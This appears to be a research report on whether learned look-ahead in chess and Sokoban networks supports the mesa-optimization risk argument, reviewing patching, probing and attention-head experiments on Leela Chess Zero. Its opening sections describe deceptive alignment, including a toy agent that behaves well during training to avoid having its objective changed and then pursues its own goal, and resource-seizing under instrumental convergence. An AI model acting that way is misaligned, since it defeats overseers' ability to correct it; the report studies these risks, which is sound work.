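# What learned look-ahead in game-playing networks implies for mesa-optimization risk

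## What does the mesa-optimization argument claim, and where does look-ahead enter it?

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. Developers choose a training objective, a formula that scores how well the network does at some task. A procedure called gradient descent then sets the parameters by repeatedly changing them a little in the direction that improves the score. Running the trained network on an input, such as a chess position, is called a forward pass. Each layer transforms the previous layer's output, and the last layer produces a result, such as a probability for every legal move. A forward pass takes a fixed amount of computation, however hard the position is.

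The training objective defines good performance, but not how the network achieves it. Two networks could play chess equally well, one by using thousands of rules of thumb about what good moves look like, and the other by working out what will happen a few moves from now and choosing accordingly. Some AI safety researchers worry about a strong version of the second possibility, in which training produces a network that itself searches for ways to achieve a goal, and the goal is not quite the one its developers intended. They call a network that searches in this way a mesa-optimizer.

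For several years, the worry about mesa-optimization was based mostly on theory. Starting in 2024, researchers studying the internals of trained networks reported that some chess and Sokoban networks represent their own future moves and use them to choose the current one. (Sokoban is a puzzle game about pushing boxes onto targets.) Whether these findings support the worry depends on what exactly the worry is.

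### Optimizers and mesa-optimizers

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) gives the standard statement of the mesa-optimization argument. It calls a system an optimizer if the system internally searches through possible outputs, plans, policies or strategies for ones that score high on an objective function, and explicitly represents that function.

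This definition concerns what goes on inside a system, so good results alone don't satisfy it. A bottle cap reliably keeps water in a bottle, but it isn't an optimizer because it runs no search. The search happened earlier, when a person looked through possible designs for one that would hold water. Similarly, Hubinger and colleagues say that training optimizes image classifiers for low error, but that the classifiers generally do no optimizing themselves. A program that predicts the outcomes of several plans and picks the best one is an optimizer.

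Gradient descent is also an optimizer, since it searches through parameter settings for ones that score well on the training objective. Hubinger and colleagues call it the base optimizer. If the network it finds is itself an optimizer, that network is a mesa-optimizer, and its objective is the mesa-objective. They take "mesa" from a Greek word for "below", as the opposite of "meta". The term "mesa-optimizer" refers to the whole network, because of the algorithm it runs, and not to a separate agent inside it.

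Hubinger and colleagues illustrate mesa-optimization with an analogy to biological evolution, which selects organisms for how well they pass on their genes. Most organisms, such as plants, carry out fixed responses that evolution has tuned. Humans plan, but for things like food, company and comfort rather than for passing on their genes, so a person may decide not to have children. Hubinger and colleagues offer the analogy mainly to explain the concepts and don't expect it to hold up under close scrutiny.

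Not everyone accepts the definition. In an interview with Filan (2021), Hubinger called it mechanistic and said that optimization is notoriously difficult to define. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) write in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* that no examples of mesa-optimizers existed in 2019 and that their Sokoban network is now one. Whether the network qualifies depends partly on how strictly one reads "search" and "objective" in the definition.

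### How the two objectives can come apart

Developers write the training objective. Nobody writes the mesa-objective; it is whatever the base optimizer happened to find that produced good results. Hubinger and colleagues express the relation in two lines:

$$\theta^* = \arg\max_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}\big(O_{\text{base}}(\pi_\theta)\big), \quad \text{where} \quad \pi_\theta = \arg\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}\big(O_{\text{mesa}}(\pi \mid \theta)\big)$$

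Here θ stands for the network's parameters and π for a policy, meaning a rule that assigns actions to situations. The first expression describes training, which selects the parameters whose policy does best on O_base. The second describes the mesa-optimizer, which, given its parameters, follows the policy that does best on its own objective, O_mesa. This is an idealization, since a real network would optimize imperfectly. Training scores the policy, not O_mesa, so if two different mesa-objectives lead to the same behaviour on the training data, the score doesn't directly favour either. Training might still favour the simpler objective, or the one that takes less computation, and neither is necessarily the one the developers wanted.

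A mesa-optimizer is pseudo-aligned if its objective agrees with the training objective on the training data but not reliably elsewhere. Hubinger and colleagues give the example of an agent trained to navigate mazes in which every door is red, with a reward of 1 for reaching a door. "Reach a door" and "reach something red" earn the same reward in all of these mazes. In a maze with blue doors and some red objects that are not doors, the agent may go to a blue door, as intended, or it may navigate competently to a red object. The second outcome worries people more than an ordinary failure, such as wandering into walls, because the agent still has all its skill and uses it to pursue the wrong objective.

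Richer training data would help in the maze, but Hubinger and colleagues also describe a case in which the data already show what the reward depends on. Suppose that pressing a button always turns on a lamp ten seconds later, that nothing else turns it on, and that the reward depends only on the lamp. The ten-second delay shows that the reward comes from the lamp rather than the button. Yet an agent that maximizes button presses and an agent that maximizes light both press the button as often as they can, so training, which selects on behavior, favors neither.

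Deceptive alignment is the most extreme form of pseudo-alignment, in which the mesa-optimizer behaves well in training because it predicts that bad behaviour would change its parameters. Hubinger and colleagues give a toy example in which an agent makes five runs on a small grid, and only the first two are training. Training rewards reaching corner A, but the agent's own objective is to reach corner B as often as possible. If it goes to B in the first run, training rewrites its objective and it reaches B only once. If it goes to A in both training runs and to B afterwards, it reaches B three times. They list three conditions for deceptive alignment: the objective must extend across parameter updates, the system must have some model of what training selects for, and it must expect the threat of modification to end. It is hard to imagine a chess network meeting the second condition when its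 only input is the current position, so the game-playing experiments bear mainly on simpler cases, like the red doors.

### The argument in six steps

People fear that training could produce a system that competently pursues an unintended goal in the world. Reaching that conclusion from a network that represents its future moves requires several further claims. This report divides the argument into six steps, though Hubinger and colleagues do not number it this way.

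1. The network looks ahead: it represents specific future moves and uses them to choose the present move.
2. It compares alternatives, generating more than one candidate move or plan and ranking them by some score.
3. The score amounts to an objective represented inside the network.
4. The search governs what the network does.
5. The objective differs from the intended one in a way that matters.
6. The search works across domains, including the real world.

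Steps 2 and 3 together come close to the definition of an optimizer. Step 1 isn't strictly part of that definition, because a network could generate several outputs and rank them without representing anything about the future. It comes first because in a game like chess it is natural to search over sequences of moves, and because the most alarming scenarios involve systems that plan.

Step 3 assumes that search gives a network enough structure for us to expect a coherent objective. But a network might score different kinds of positions in different ways, with no single goal that sums up the scores. Hubinger and colleagues state the assumption in a footnote. They think it is reasonable but acknowledge that it is unclear whether search is either necessary or sufficient for coherence. Those who object that search absorbed into a network's weights has no coherent goal are disputing this assumption.

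In their paper, step 4 is true by definition, since the mesa-objective is the one the system actively uses in its optimization. In a real network the step needs evidence, because a search process might be only one of many influences on the output. Step 5 is pseudo-alignment, though some differences between objectives are harmless. Step 6 reflects their remark that optimizers are of particular concern when their objectives and search procedures generalize to the real world. They also discuss what would make training more likely to find a mesa-optimizer, such as varied tasks and large models, but this question is more about future systems than current networks.

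### One line or two

Researchers sometimes use "planning", "look-ahead" and "search" interchangeably, but the mesa-optimization argument depends on distinguishing look-ahead from search. A chess puzzle in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the difference. White's only winning move is to put a knight on g6, where a black pawn can take it. Black's only reply is to take the knight, and White then checkmates by moving a rook to h4.

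The knight move looks like a blunder when judged by the material on the board. A network that has only rules of thumb could still find it, if training had left it with a rule that favours such sacrifices when the pieces stand in a certain pattern. That rule would refer only to the present position. A network that looks ahead represents the later move, rook to h4, somewhere in its internal state, and that representation raises the probability the network gives to the knight move now. This is look-ahead along a single forcing line, and it does not require the network to have examined any other first move.

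Filan (2024), in *Erik Jenner on Learned Look-Ahead*, suggested a position in which White can force mate by two different lines, one starting with a knight move and the other with a rook move. A network that searches would follow both lines, evaluate where each ends, and choose by the result. Filan also described how one might catch a network doing something like this. Suppose the network prefers the knight line, and an experimenter alters its internal state to remove the prospect of the knight mate. If the network then switches to the rook line, its choice depended on what it predicted about each line. A network that had followed only the knight line would have no rook mate to fall back on, though it might still play the rook move for other reasons.

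Jenner told Filan that his team's experiments do not distinguish between two algorithms. In one, the network identifies a checkmate that would be good to play later and finds a move now that prepares it. In the other, it takes several possible moves, works out good follow-ups to each, and uses those to evaluate the moves. Both count as look-ahead because future moves matter to the present choice, but only the second counts as search. Jenner and colleagues list this among the paper's limitations, since they studied a single line of play and did not test whether the network compares several. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, reports some evidence that networks from the same family do compare several lines.

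The choice of puzzles partly explains the gap. Jenner's team kept positions where the opponent has one clear reply, because then there is one correct future move and the experimenters know what to look for inside the network. If the opponent had two good replies, the follow-up would depend on which one they played, and the experiments would get much messier. This is a sensible way to test step 1, but it selects the positions where a comparison between lines would be hardest to see.

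*Reverse-engineering a neural network that plans*, a set of slides by Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues on the Sokoban work, makes a similar distinction. It defines a plan as a sequence of actions from a start state to a goal state, and search as an algorithm that considers many plans and picks the best by some criterion. A network can have a plan without having searched for it, just as a person can know the route to work without having compared routes that morning.

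### Why researchers went looking for planning

Researchers study chess networks partly because work on mesa-optimization had already used chess as an example. In 2019 the strongest chess programs combined a neural network with a hand-written search procedure. Hubinger and colleagues remarked that if a network could learn to play chess well without such a procedure, it would plausibly have to learn something like a tree search internally, and would then be a mesa-optimizer. Networks have since learned to play strong chess in a single forward pass per move, so researchers could examine one for internal search.

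The other part is a view about where the danger lies, which Adrià Garriga-Alonso, a researcher at the AI safety organisation FAR.AI, set out in a short talk, *Understanding Planning in Neural Networks*. He said that planning is the most likely source of existential risk (the risk of human extinction or something comparably final) that needs no human intervention. He added that this is by no means most of the existential risk, only a part worth eliminating. His reason is the instrumental convergence thesis, the claim that very different long-term goals share some intermediate steps. His example is seizing resources, because resources help with almost any goal.

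The thesis is much more worrying for a system that plans than for one that doesn't. A collection of rules of thumb would include "acquire resources" only if training had rewarded something like it. A planner can arrive at the same strategy in a situation that training never covered, by working out that acquiring resources leads to its goal. This is why evidence of look-ahead, even in a board game, drew interest from outside game-playing research.

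Garriga-Alonso said that people had long discussed this worry with very little empirical work to go on, and he described his project as testing mesa-optimizers empirically. He hypothesized that the network contains candidate plans, each with an evaluation of how well it serves the objective, and that small models trained to read a network's internal state could detect both. Of the six steps, he hoped to find steps 2 and 3 directly. He chose Sokoban over language models because it seemed hard to probe a language model for its goals, "whatever they are".

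*Pacing Outside the Box*, a summary of FAR.AI's early Sokoban results, describes a longer-term programme to detect mesa-optimizers automatically, understand their goals, and then modify the goals or the planning to match what the developers intended. In January 2025, Garriga-Alonso told Filan (2025) that he wanted to use such methods to detect a network's goals and what it might be scheming towards.

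Jenner told Filan that concern about existential risk partly inspired the chess project. People in the field often say that models would be scary if they could search or plan internally, he said, so a general method for detecting that would be useful. In hindsight, he thought the project's effect on the risk was "probably not that amazing".

### What look-ahead alone leaves open

Suppose we knew for certain that, as step 1 claims, some chess network represents the rook's move to h4 on the g6 puzzle and plays the knight move because of that representation. This would count against the view that such networks only apply rules of thumb to the current position. Jenner and colleagues call their result an existence proof of look-ahead in a network that nobody trained to demonstrate it, and suggest that similar networks could serve as test beds for the risks of learned optimization. A search over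 plans would also need a way to represent future moves, so the finding makes step 2 somewhat easier to believe.

It does not establish step 2, because the network may have gone straight to the mating idea without ranking it against alternatives. Even if the network does rank alternatives, the ranking might come from many separate preferences (for open lines, for checks, for a cornered king) that together produce good chess, although nothing in the network represents winning. Step 4 is also a separate question, because a network can compute something without acting on it. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025), which repeats Jenner's analyses on other puzzles, argues that learned priors can override look-ahead in a chess network.

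The puzzles that Jenner's team used can't reveal a divergent objective either. The researchers kept only puzzles that the network solves, because there is little point in looking for the best line inside a network that has missed it. So in every position they studied, the network's choice agrees with what its developers wanted. A network that searched for checkmate and one that searched for, say, the most forcing attack on the king could both solve these puzzles, just as the two maze agents behave alike until somebody paints the doors. Learning about step 5 requires positions where the candidate objectives lead to different moves.

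A chess network takes in a board position and outputs chess moves, so however good its search is, it searches only over positions and moves. A procedure for finding checkmates need not be useful for finding anything else. Jenner suspects that any internal planning in a language model would look quite different from the unusually clean mechanisms his team found in chess.

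## Does a chess network look ahead, and how far?

Leela Chess Zero (Leela) is an open-source chess engine. It normally combines a neural network with Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS), a hand-written program that explores future positions. Jenner and colleagues studied the network without MCTS, because finding search that people had written into the engine would show nothing about what training produces. The network is a policy network, meaning that it takes a position and outputs a probability for every legal move, which it does in one forward pass. A bot on the chess site Lichess that uses only a slightly smaller version of this network has reached ratings above 2600, which is far above most amateurs but clearly below the best humans.

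### A network with 64 squares

Leela's network is a transformer, the type of network behind today's language models. A language model keeps a separate list of numbers, called activations, for each token (a word or piece of a word) and updates those lists layer by layer. Leela's network keeps one list for each of the 64 squares of the board. The version that Jenner's team studied has 15 layers and 109 million parameters, about as many parameters as the smallest version of GPT-2, a language model from 2019.

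Squares exchange information through attention heads, with 24 in each layer and 360 in all. Each head has a 64 × 64 table of weights that sets how much information each square takes in from every other square. After the last layer, the network scores each move using only the activations on the square where the piece starts and the square where it lands, called the target square.

From this, Jenner and colleagues reasoned that if the network stores the present move on the squares involved in it, it might store future moves in the same way. Information about a later rook move to h4, for example, would be stored on h4. Their results supported this for target squares, but starting squares mattered much less, and the researchers do not know why.

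The network started with some of the geometry of chess, because its input for each square encodes which other squares some type of piece could reach from there in one move. The original network also receives earlier positions from the game, but Jenner's team retrained it slightly to work without them, because altering one position is much easier than inventing a plausible history for it. The retrained network played as well as the original. Nobody designed the network to represent future moves, although it was trained to imitate the results of an earlier version's tree search.

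### Which positions the experiments cover

Jenner and colleagues studied positions in which looking ahead would help, and they don't claim that Leela looks ahead in every position. They started with 900,000 tactics puzzles from Lichess, each of which has a single winning move and comes with the best line of play for both sides. They count each player's turn as one move, so in the g6 puzzle described earlier, the knight's move to g6 is the first move, the pawn's capture is the second, and the rook's move to h4 is the third.

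Rules of thumb are enough to solve many of these puzzles. To remove the easy ones, the team discarded every puzzle in which a much weaker chess network, with 390,000 parameters, gave more than 10% probability to any of the winning side's moves. They also discarded puzzles in which Leela gave less than 50% to any of those moves or the weak network gave less than 50% to the opponent's reply. About 22,500 puzzles remained, or 2.5% of the original set.

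Jenner and colleagues first used ordinary tactics puzzles and got promising but noisy results, often with small effects. After they removed the puzzles that the weak network could solve, patterns they had seen in a fraction of the puzzles appeared much more reliably. In effect, they were now studying whatever allows the strong network to beat the weak one.

The filter limits the results to a narrow slice of chess. Jenner remarked that, anecdotally, the mechanisms are much less common in random positions, and that a lot of Leela's strength comes from good decisions in ordinary positions, which add up over a game. The filter also favours sacrifices. In 83% of the remaining puzzles, compared with 47% of the original set, the first two moves have the same target square, often because the opponent captures the piece that has just moved. The effects are generally much stronger in puzzles with a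 shared target square than in the others.

### Patching the square of a future move

Activation patching measures how much one part of a network matters for a particular decision. The experimenter makes a small change to the position that spoils the best move, and records the network's activations on the altered version. The experimenter then runs the network on the original position, but replaces the activations at one square in one layer with those from the altered version. If the probability of the original best move drops, that square held information that the network was using at that layer.

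Jenner's team wanted changes to the position that matter because of what happens later. An enemy pawn that attacks the square where the piece lands may spoil the move for an obvious reason. Such a change would make the experiment useless, because a network with only rules of thumb would respond to it too. For each position, they generated a few hundred candidates by adding a pawn, removing a pawn or moving some other piece. They kept those that lowered Leela's probability for the best move below 10% while hardly affecting the weak network, and from these picked the one that changed the weak network's output least.

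In the g6 puzzle, the two inputs differ only on h6, which lies between the rook's future square and the black king. Overwriting h6 has the largest effect in the early layers. In the middle layers h4 becomes important, and in the late layers g6 has the largest effect. We would expect h6 to matter early because the inputs differ there, and g6 to matter late because the knight move's score is computed partly from that square. But nothing in the architecture makes h4 special. The best explanation for its importance is that the rook is going to give checkmate there.

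The same thing happens across the dataset. Jenner and colleagues measured effects in log odds, $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, where p is the probability of the best move. In layer 10, overwriting the third move's target square lowered the log odds by 1.88 on average, enough to lower a probability from 50% to 13%. For comparison, they excluded the changed square and the two target squares, then took the largest effect among the remaining 61 squares in each puzzle. These effects averaged 0.55, enough to lower a probability from 50% to about 37%. This comparison is demanding because taking the largest of 61 effects will pick up any square that happens to be important in that position.

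The target square of the second move, the opponent's reply, shows no such effect. The researchers suggest that the reply may be too obvious in these puzzles to need much representation. Another possibility is that removing the opponent's best reply doesn't make the first move look worse.

### Cutting a single connection

Information on h4 can affect the knight move only if it reaches the squares from which the network computes that move's score. Jenner's team therefore patched the attention heads one at a time to find which might carry it. Patching L12H12, the twelfth head in the twelfth layer, had a far larger effect than patching any other. In 29.8% of the puzzles, the largest of this head's 4,096 attention weights was the one that carries information from the third move's target square to the first move's. They describe the head as moving information "backward in time" because it carries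 information about a later move to a square used to choose the current one.

They then set that one weight to zero and changed nothing else. In more than 10% of the puzzles, the log odds of the best move fell by more than 1.5, enough to take a move from 50% to below 18%. Setting the head's other 4,095 weights to zero together had a much smaller effect. The network uses about 1.5 million attention weights on each position, yet removing a single one can change its move.

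But in the minority of puzzles where the first two moves land on different squares, zeroing the 4,095 other weights did more damage than zeroing the one, and the head as a whole mattered less. L12H12 seems to specialize partly in lines where the opponent captures the piece that has just moved. Other heads may carry information back in other kinds of positions.

If the network uses a future move, it should also represent what that move would achieve. Jenner and colleagues found 22 heads whose weights follow the moves of a knight, 27 that follow a bishop and 29 that follow a rook. They reasoned that if the third move puts a rook on h4, the rook heads might work out what it would attack from there. To test this, they blocked the flow of information out of the third move's target square in the heads for the type of piece that moved. They kept only the link to the piece's starting square, so that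 the network could still represent the move itself. They used puzzles whose solutions continue past the third move, where the move still has consequences to work out. In 60% of these puzzles, the log odds of the best move fell by at least 1.5. Blocking the same links in the heads for other pieces, or the links from a random square, had little effect.

### Reading out a future move

A probe is a small model that researchers train to read a piece of information out of a network's activations. If a probe can predict the third move from the activations on the starting position, the network has represented something closely related to that move. Jenner's team used a probe of this form:

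$$\Pr(t_3 = y \mid t_1) = \operatorname{softmax}_y\big(h_y^{\top} U^{\top} V\, h_{t_1} + c\big)$$

Here $t_1$ and $t_3$ are the target squares of the first and third moves, and $h_y$ is the list of activations on square y. Training sets the matrices U and V and the constant c. The formula scores each square based on its activations and those on the first move's target square, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. An attention head computes its weights in almost the same way, and the team chose the formula because of what they had seen in L12H12.

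A separate probe for each layer of Leela learned to predict the third move from 70% of the puzzles and was tested on the rest. Accuracy mostly rose from layer to layer and peaked at 92% after layer 12. The same kind of probe reached only 15% when trained on a copy of Leela with random parameters, so it relies mostly on what the trained network has already computed rather than working out the third move by itself from the raw position.

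The probe result alone would not show that Leela looks ahead. In these puzzles the position determines the third move, so a detailed enough description of the position might contain that move in some form, whether or not the network uses it. Jenner told Filan that with only the probe he would be worried about any claim about the network's mechanism. His team also tried removing what the probe had found from the activations. Leela's play got worse, but arbitrary changes to the activations often did as much harm. They have no experiment in which inserting a different future move with the probe makes the network change its present move to suit. The case for look-ahead therefore depends mostly on the patching and the cut connections, which show that the information affects the network's choice.

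Those effects are large where they appear, but Jenner said in the same interview that some puzzles show basically no effect, even after all the filtering. His team looked at some of these by hand and could often explain why, though he granted that these explanations perhaps shouldn't convince readers. He guesses that the network does some look-ahead in every position, but that it has little influence where rules of thumb already give the right move.

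### Five moves, perhaps seven

Cruz repeated the experiments on longer lines, using the same retrained network. He used the existing puzzles for lines of three and five moves and built a new set of about 2,200 for lines of seven. Long puzzles are rare, so he had to relax the filter for them. He allowed puzzles where the weak network gave the first move up to 20% probability, and he set no condition on the probability it gave the opponent's reply.

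Cruz suspected that averaging over all puzzles hides differences between them, because the earlier results were much stronger after sacrifices. He sorted the puzzles by which moves share a target square, giving each move a digit for its target square and numbering the squares in order of appearance. The g6 puzzle is labeled 112 because the knight and the capturing pawn land on the same square and the rook lands on another. For three-move puzzles, the effect of patching the third move's target square depends heavily on this pattern.

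| Pattern | What happens | Effect of patching the third move's square |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 112 | The opponent captures the piece that has just moved, and the player then moves elsewhere | Strong |
| 123 | All three moves land on different squares | Moderate |
| 122 | The opponent moves to a new square, and the player captures there | Weak |

The same order holds two moves later. Patching the fifth move's square has a strong effect in 11223 puzzles, where the last three moves repeat the sacrifice pattern, and hardly any in 11233 puzzles. Similarly, in 11223 puzzles, head L12H12 carries information from the fifth move's square to the squares of both the first and third moves. Cruz infers that the network has learned mechanisms that respond to a pattern of moves wherever it occurs in the line. A few groups of puzzles don't fit his rule, and in some groups no single head stands out.

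Whether the line ends in checkmate also matters. L12H12 does more when it does, while L12H17, a head in the same layer, does more when it doesn't. If the network had one general procedure for following a line of moves, we might expect it to use the same heads in both cases. But if it had memorized each pattern separately, there would be little reason for the same head to handle the third move in some puzzles and the fifth in others.

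Cruz concludes that the network can process information about positions up to seven moves ahead. He counts both players' turns, starting with the present move, so the seventh move is the player's own fourth. The evidence for the seventh move is weak. Patching its square has a small effect, and a probe for that square does only slightly better than on a random network. The evidence for the fifth move is stronger, at least in some types of puzzle. Probes can also read out the opponent's moves with good accuracy, though patching the squares of those moves has no clear effect. The network may use this information indirectly, in a way that patching doesn't detect, or it may not use it at all.

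### Calculation or familiar patterns?

In the comments on Jenner and colleagues' presentation of their paper on the online forum LessWrong, a user called p.b. proposed a rival explanation for all of this evidence. On this account, Leela has learned to recognise patterns that span several moves. For example, it learns that a knight move to g6 is often good when the enemy king is on h8, another piece covers g8, and a rook is ready to go to the h-file. At first it also suggests the move in positions where it fails. With more training it learns the exceptions, such as a black knight on g2 that guards h4, or a black bishop on d2 that can drop back to h6 and block the check.

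A network that recognises patterns would also need to register whether the rook can use h4, so patching h4 would hurt it just as it hurts Leela. It would differ from a network that follows the line move by move only in unfamiliar positions. Suppose no training game had included a bishop dropping back to block this mate. The network that follows the line could still find the block, because it has learned from other positions how bishops move and how pieces block checks. The pattern-recognising network would miss the block, play the knight move and lose a piece.

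Jenner replied that he sees a continuous range between these two cases. A network could learn the g6 trick for exactly those squares, a version that also works on the other side of the board, or the more general fact that the pawn guarding g6 can't safely capture any piece that arrives there. Each version is more general than the last, and pattern recognition doesn't turn into an algorithm at any particular step. He placed Leela somewhere in the middle, citing the attention heads as mechanisms that apply to a broad range of positions. To p.b., everything on Jenner's list was still pattern recognition. Looking ahead, in p.b.'s sense, means going through the moves and checking what is there, so that one can be certain of a checkmate one has never seen before.

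In September 2024, p.b. tested whether Leela looks ahead in *Evidence against Learned Search in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*. Leela outputs move probabilities and the chances of a win, a draw and a loss. If it picks the first move of a mating line because it has calculated the mate, it should also predict a win, but if it picks the move because similar moves tend to be good, its predicted chance of a win might stay low.

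The test used chess compositions, which are invented problems rather than positions from real games. They tend to look unusual, so they ought to be hard for a network that depends on familiar patterns. From 193,704 problems on the website of a German association of problem composers, p.b. removed those with made-up rules and checked the solutions with another engine. Many of the rest were unsuitable because White was winning easily and the challenge was only to win fast, which Leela was not trained to do. Removing these left 1,895 problems with just one winning move, of which 1,274 were forced mates in fewer than ten turns.

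Leela found the right first move in slightly more than half of the problems. It solved the deeper mates more often than the shallow ones, even though longer mates are harder for humans and search programs to find. p.b. suspects that this is because composers of short problems make the first move more surprising. Leela predicted about a 40% chance of winning in the problems it solved, regardless of depth, and about 30% in those it missed. The prediction also depended heavily on material. When White was far enough behind, it fell to around zero even in problems where Leela had chosen the winning move.

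These numbers are hard to reconcile with the idea that Leela usually solves such problems by finding the mate. A mate in eight is far beyond the distance at which Cruz found any sign of look-ahead, so the result for deep mates isn't surprising. But a mate in two takes only three moves as Jenner counts them, which is well within that distance, and Leela still gave White only about a 40% chance.

Jenner answered that the problems are so hard that Leela often gets the first move right by a kind of luck, because the move looks natural even to a player who doesn't know why it works. His team had used the weak network to exclude such cases. If a weak network that is decent at picking natural-looking moves misses a move that Leela finds, Leela has probably picked up on the tactic behind it. p.b. had considered the same filter but expected critics to object that it selects the problems networks are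 worst at.

Jenner and colleagues repeated their interventions while measuring Leela's predicted chance of winning instead of its choice of move, and got similar results. So on their puzzles, information about the third move also contributes to that prediction. This makes it unlikely that Leela's move choice and predicted chance of winning are as loosely connected on these puzzles as they seem to be on the compositions. Part of the reason may be that composed problems often allow several defences, whereas Jenner's puzzles have one clear reply at each turn.

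p.b. and Jenner ended up closer to agreement than they began. p.b. conceded that the results are compatible with Leela relying mostly on patterns and occasionally benefiting from look-ahead, but thought they ruled out calculation as a substantial part of its strength. Jenner would not go as far as "ruled out", since the compositions are also a special selection. But he found it quite plausible that look-ahead accounts for only a small part of how well Leela plays, and he expected most of its parameters to store knowledge and patterns. Cruz likewise says he can't determine whether he has observed true planning or sophisticated pattern matching.

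This dispute has limited bearing on step 1 of the risk argument, because a sufficiently detailed pattern that includes "the rook will be able to go to h4" arguably counts as look-ahead too. On either reading, the evidence supports step 1 for a few percent of tactical puzzles, and the share of ordinary play is unknown. It is also unknown how far the mechanism would generalize to situations unlike those in training, and the fear of a system that invents new strategies depends on that.

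### Does Leela weigh one line against another?

Every policy network ranks the legal moves by giving each a probability, so step 2 would mean little if ranking alone satisfied it. The interesting possibility is that the ranking depends on what would follow each of several moves, considered at the same time.

Cruz looked for interactions between alternative lines in puzzles where Leela gives each of two first moves a probability of at least 30% and strongly favors one continuation after each. He excluded checkmates and required the first and third moves of the two lines to land on four different squares. Out of more than four million Lichess puzzles, 609 qualified. He then patched squares from one line, B, and measured the effect on the other, A. Patching the square of line B's first move consistently made line A's first move more likely, and patching the square of line B's third move often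 did too. This resembles the switch between mating lines that Filan had proposed as a sign of search.

However, Leela's probabilities have to add up to 100%, so anything that lowers one move's score raises the probability of the others. Cruz's result shows that Leela represents a follow-up for each of two candidate moves, and that each follow-up supports its own first move, but it doesn't show that any part of the network compares the two lines before the scores are converted to probabilities. L12H12 seems to handle them independently. The samples are also small, with 36 to 111 puzzles in each of the four groups he reports, and the effects vary from group to group.

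Jenner told Filan about a test that avoids this problem by measuring the network's evaluation of the position instead of its move probabilities. In puzzles with two ways to start a winning attack, his team interfered with one of them, and the evaluation stayed high. When they interfered with both, it dropped by more than the two separate effects combined. The network behaved as if it had computed "this line wins or that line wins". But they tried this on only a handful of puzzles, found it hard to automate, and never published it.

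A newer and stronger Leela network also seems to consider several candidate moves at once. In *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026) broke the network's computations down into thousands of simpler features, many of which correspond to recognisable chess ideas, such as a square where the player's queen could give mate. They suppressed features one at a time to trace which ones contribute to each candidate move. The pathways they found for different moves ran largely in parallel.

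One of their examples shows how far this is from a systematic search. White can checkmate immediately by taking the h7 pawn with the queen. Leela gives that move 28.8%, less than the 35.8% it gives to a pawn capture that doesn't end the game. A program that checked the result of every legal move would find the mate in one step. Lin and colleagues trace the mistake to features that overweight a defensive concern around White's g2 pawn. The network may detect the mate but have other influences outweigh it, as *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* reports in other positions.

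Cruz found something similar when he built positions with two different mates in two, which he could not find in the Lichess puzzles. Even in fairly simple cases, Leela sometimes played neither. So step 2 has limited support, in that Leela can develop more than one line and what comes later in a line affects how likely Leela is to play its first move. There is no good evidence yet that Leela goes through its options thoroughly or compares them in a separate step.

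## Does the chess network act on what its look-ahead finds?

Lin and colleagues examined a position in which Leela missed a checkmate. It suggests that Leela can detect a winning move and still play another, but a single position is weak evidence. Step 4 is the claim that the search governs what the network does. To judge it, we need to know how often the result of Leela's look-ahead doesn't determine its move, and what does in those cases.

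*Iterative Inference in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek, 2025) studies how Leela's choice of move develops from layer to layer. The current version, retitled *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, focuses on puzzles where a middle layer favours the winning move but the final output doesn't.

### Reading a move from every layer

Leela normally turns its activations into move probabilities after the last layer. The logit lens applies that final step to the activations of an earlier layer. This gives the move the network would play if the remaining layers contributed nothing. A researcher writing as nostalgebraist introduced the technique for language models in 2020.

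Leela needs an adapted version because it rescales its activations within every layer, and its output step was trained on activations that had gone through all of this rescaling. Sandmann and colleagues therefore run the whole network with the later layers' contributions set to zero and the rescaling left in place. They avoid methods that train a small decoder for each layer to reproduce the final output, because this training penalizes disagreements between a layer's decoded output and the final output, which they wanted to find.

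The moves read from each layer make sense as chess. In one puzzle, the early layers favour greedy captures, layer 9 a queen check, layer 12 a quiet rook move, and the final output the winning knight sacrifice. In a tournament between the layers, the raw input had a chess rating of 351, layer 10 had 1082, the second-to-last layer 1670 and the full network 2268. The late layers also reorder the moves a great deal, and before them a layer's ranking of the moves has almost no relation to the final ranking.

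### Forgotten puzzles

A forgotten puzzle is one where the right first move ranks first at some intermediate layer but not in the final output. Using much the same filter as Jenner and colleagues, Sandmann's team found 8,648 of them, compared with 23,601 that the network solves. They kept only puzzles where Leela gives more than 50% probability to each of the player's later moves once the earlier moves have been played. So Leela can finish all of these combinations once the first move has been made for it.

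In one example, Black can force mate in two by capturing on f1 with the queen. Leela assigns this capture a probability of 88.3% at layer 12, 30.6% at the layer before last and 5.8% in the output. Its top choice is instead to retreat the queen to c8, which leaves Black the equivalent of almost five pawns behind, according to the chess engine Stockfish. The gap is much smaller in another forgotten puzzle, where the output assigns 35.99% to a winning queen sacrifice and 36.12% to a pawn move.

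Of the forgotten puzzles, 87.3% involve a sacrifice, and more than three quarters of the correct moves give check. In 68.3% of the puzzles, Leela plays a quiet move instead. Almost half of the solutions end in checkmate, and about half of those are mates in two.

These numbers don't measure how often Leela goes wrong in ordinary games. Sandmann and colleagues point out that puzzles are adversarial by construction, because the winning move is often a sacrifice or a forcing sequence that conflicts with cautious rules of thumb.

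### Did look-ahead find the lost solutions?

In the f1 puzzle, the network already gave the capture a 45.7% probability after the first layer, too early for it to have calculated a mate. Early layers tend to favour captures, and 77.9% of the correct moves in the forgotten puzzles are captures. So a middle layer might favour the right move only because it is a capture, in which case the network later dropped a guess, not a move it had found by look-ahead.

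Sandmann and colleagues repeated the earlier look-ahead experiments on the forgotten puzzles. They counted look-ahead as present if patching the third move's target square did more damage than 95% of patches to a random square. By this measure, it was present in 85.9% of the 5,597 usable puzzles. In 61.6% of cases, cutting the single connection in head L12H12 that carries information back from the third move had a larger effect than cutting the head's other 4,095 connections together. In the f1 puzzle, cutting that single connection lowered the probability of the queen capture from 5.8% to 1.0%. Probes could read out the third move with up to 79% accuracy on the forgotten puzzles, compared with 90% on solved puzzles.

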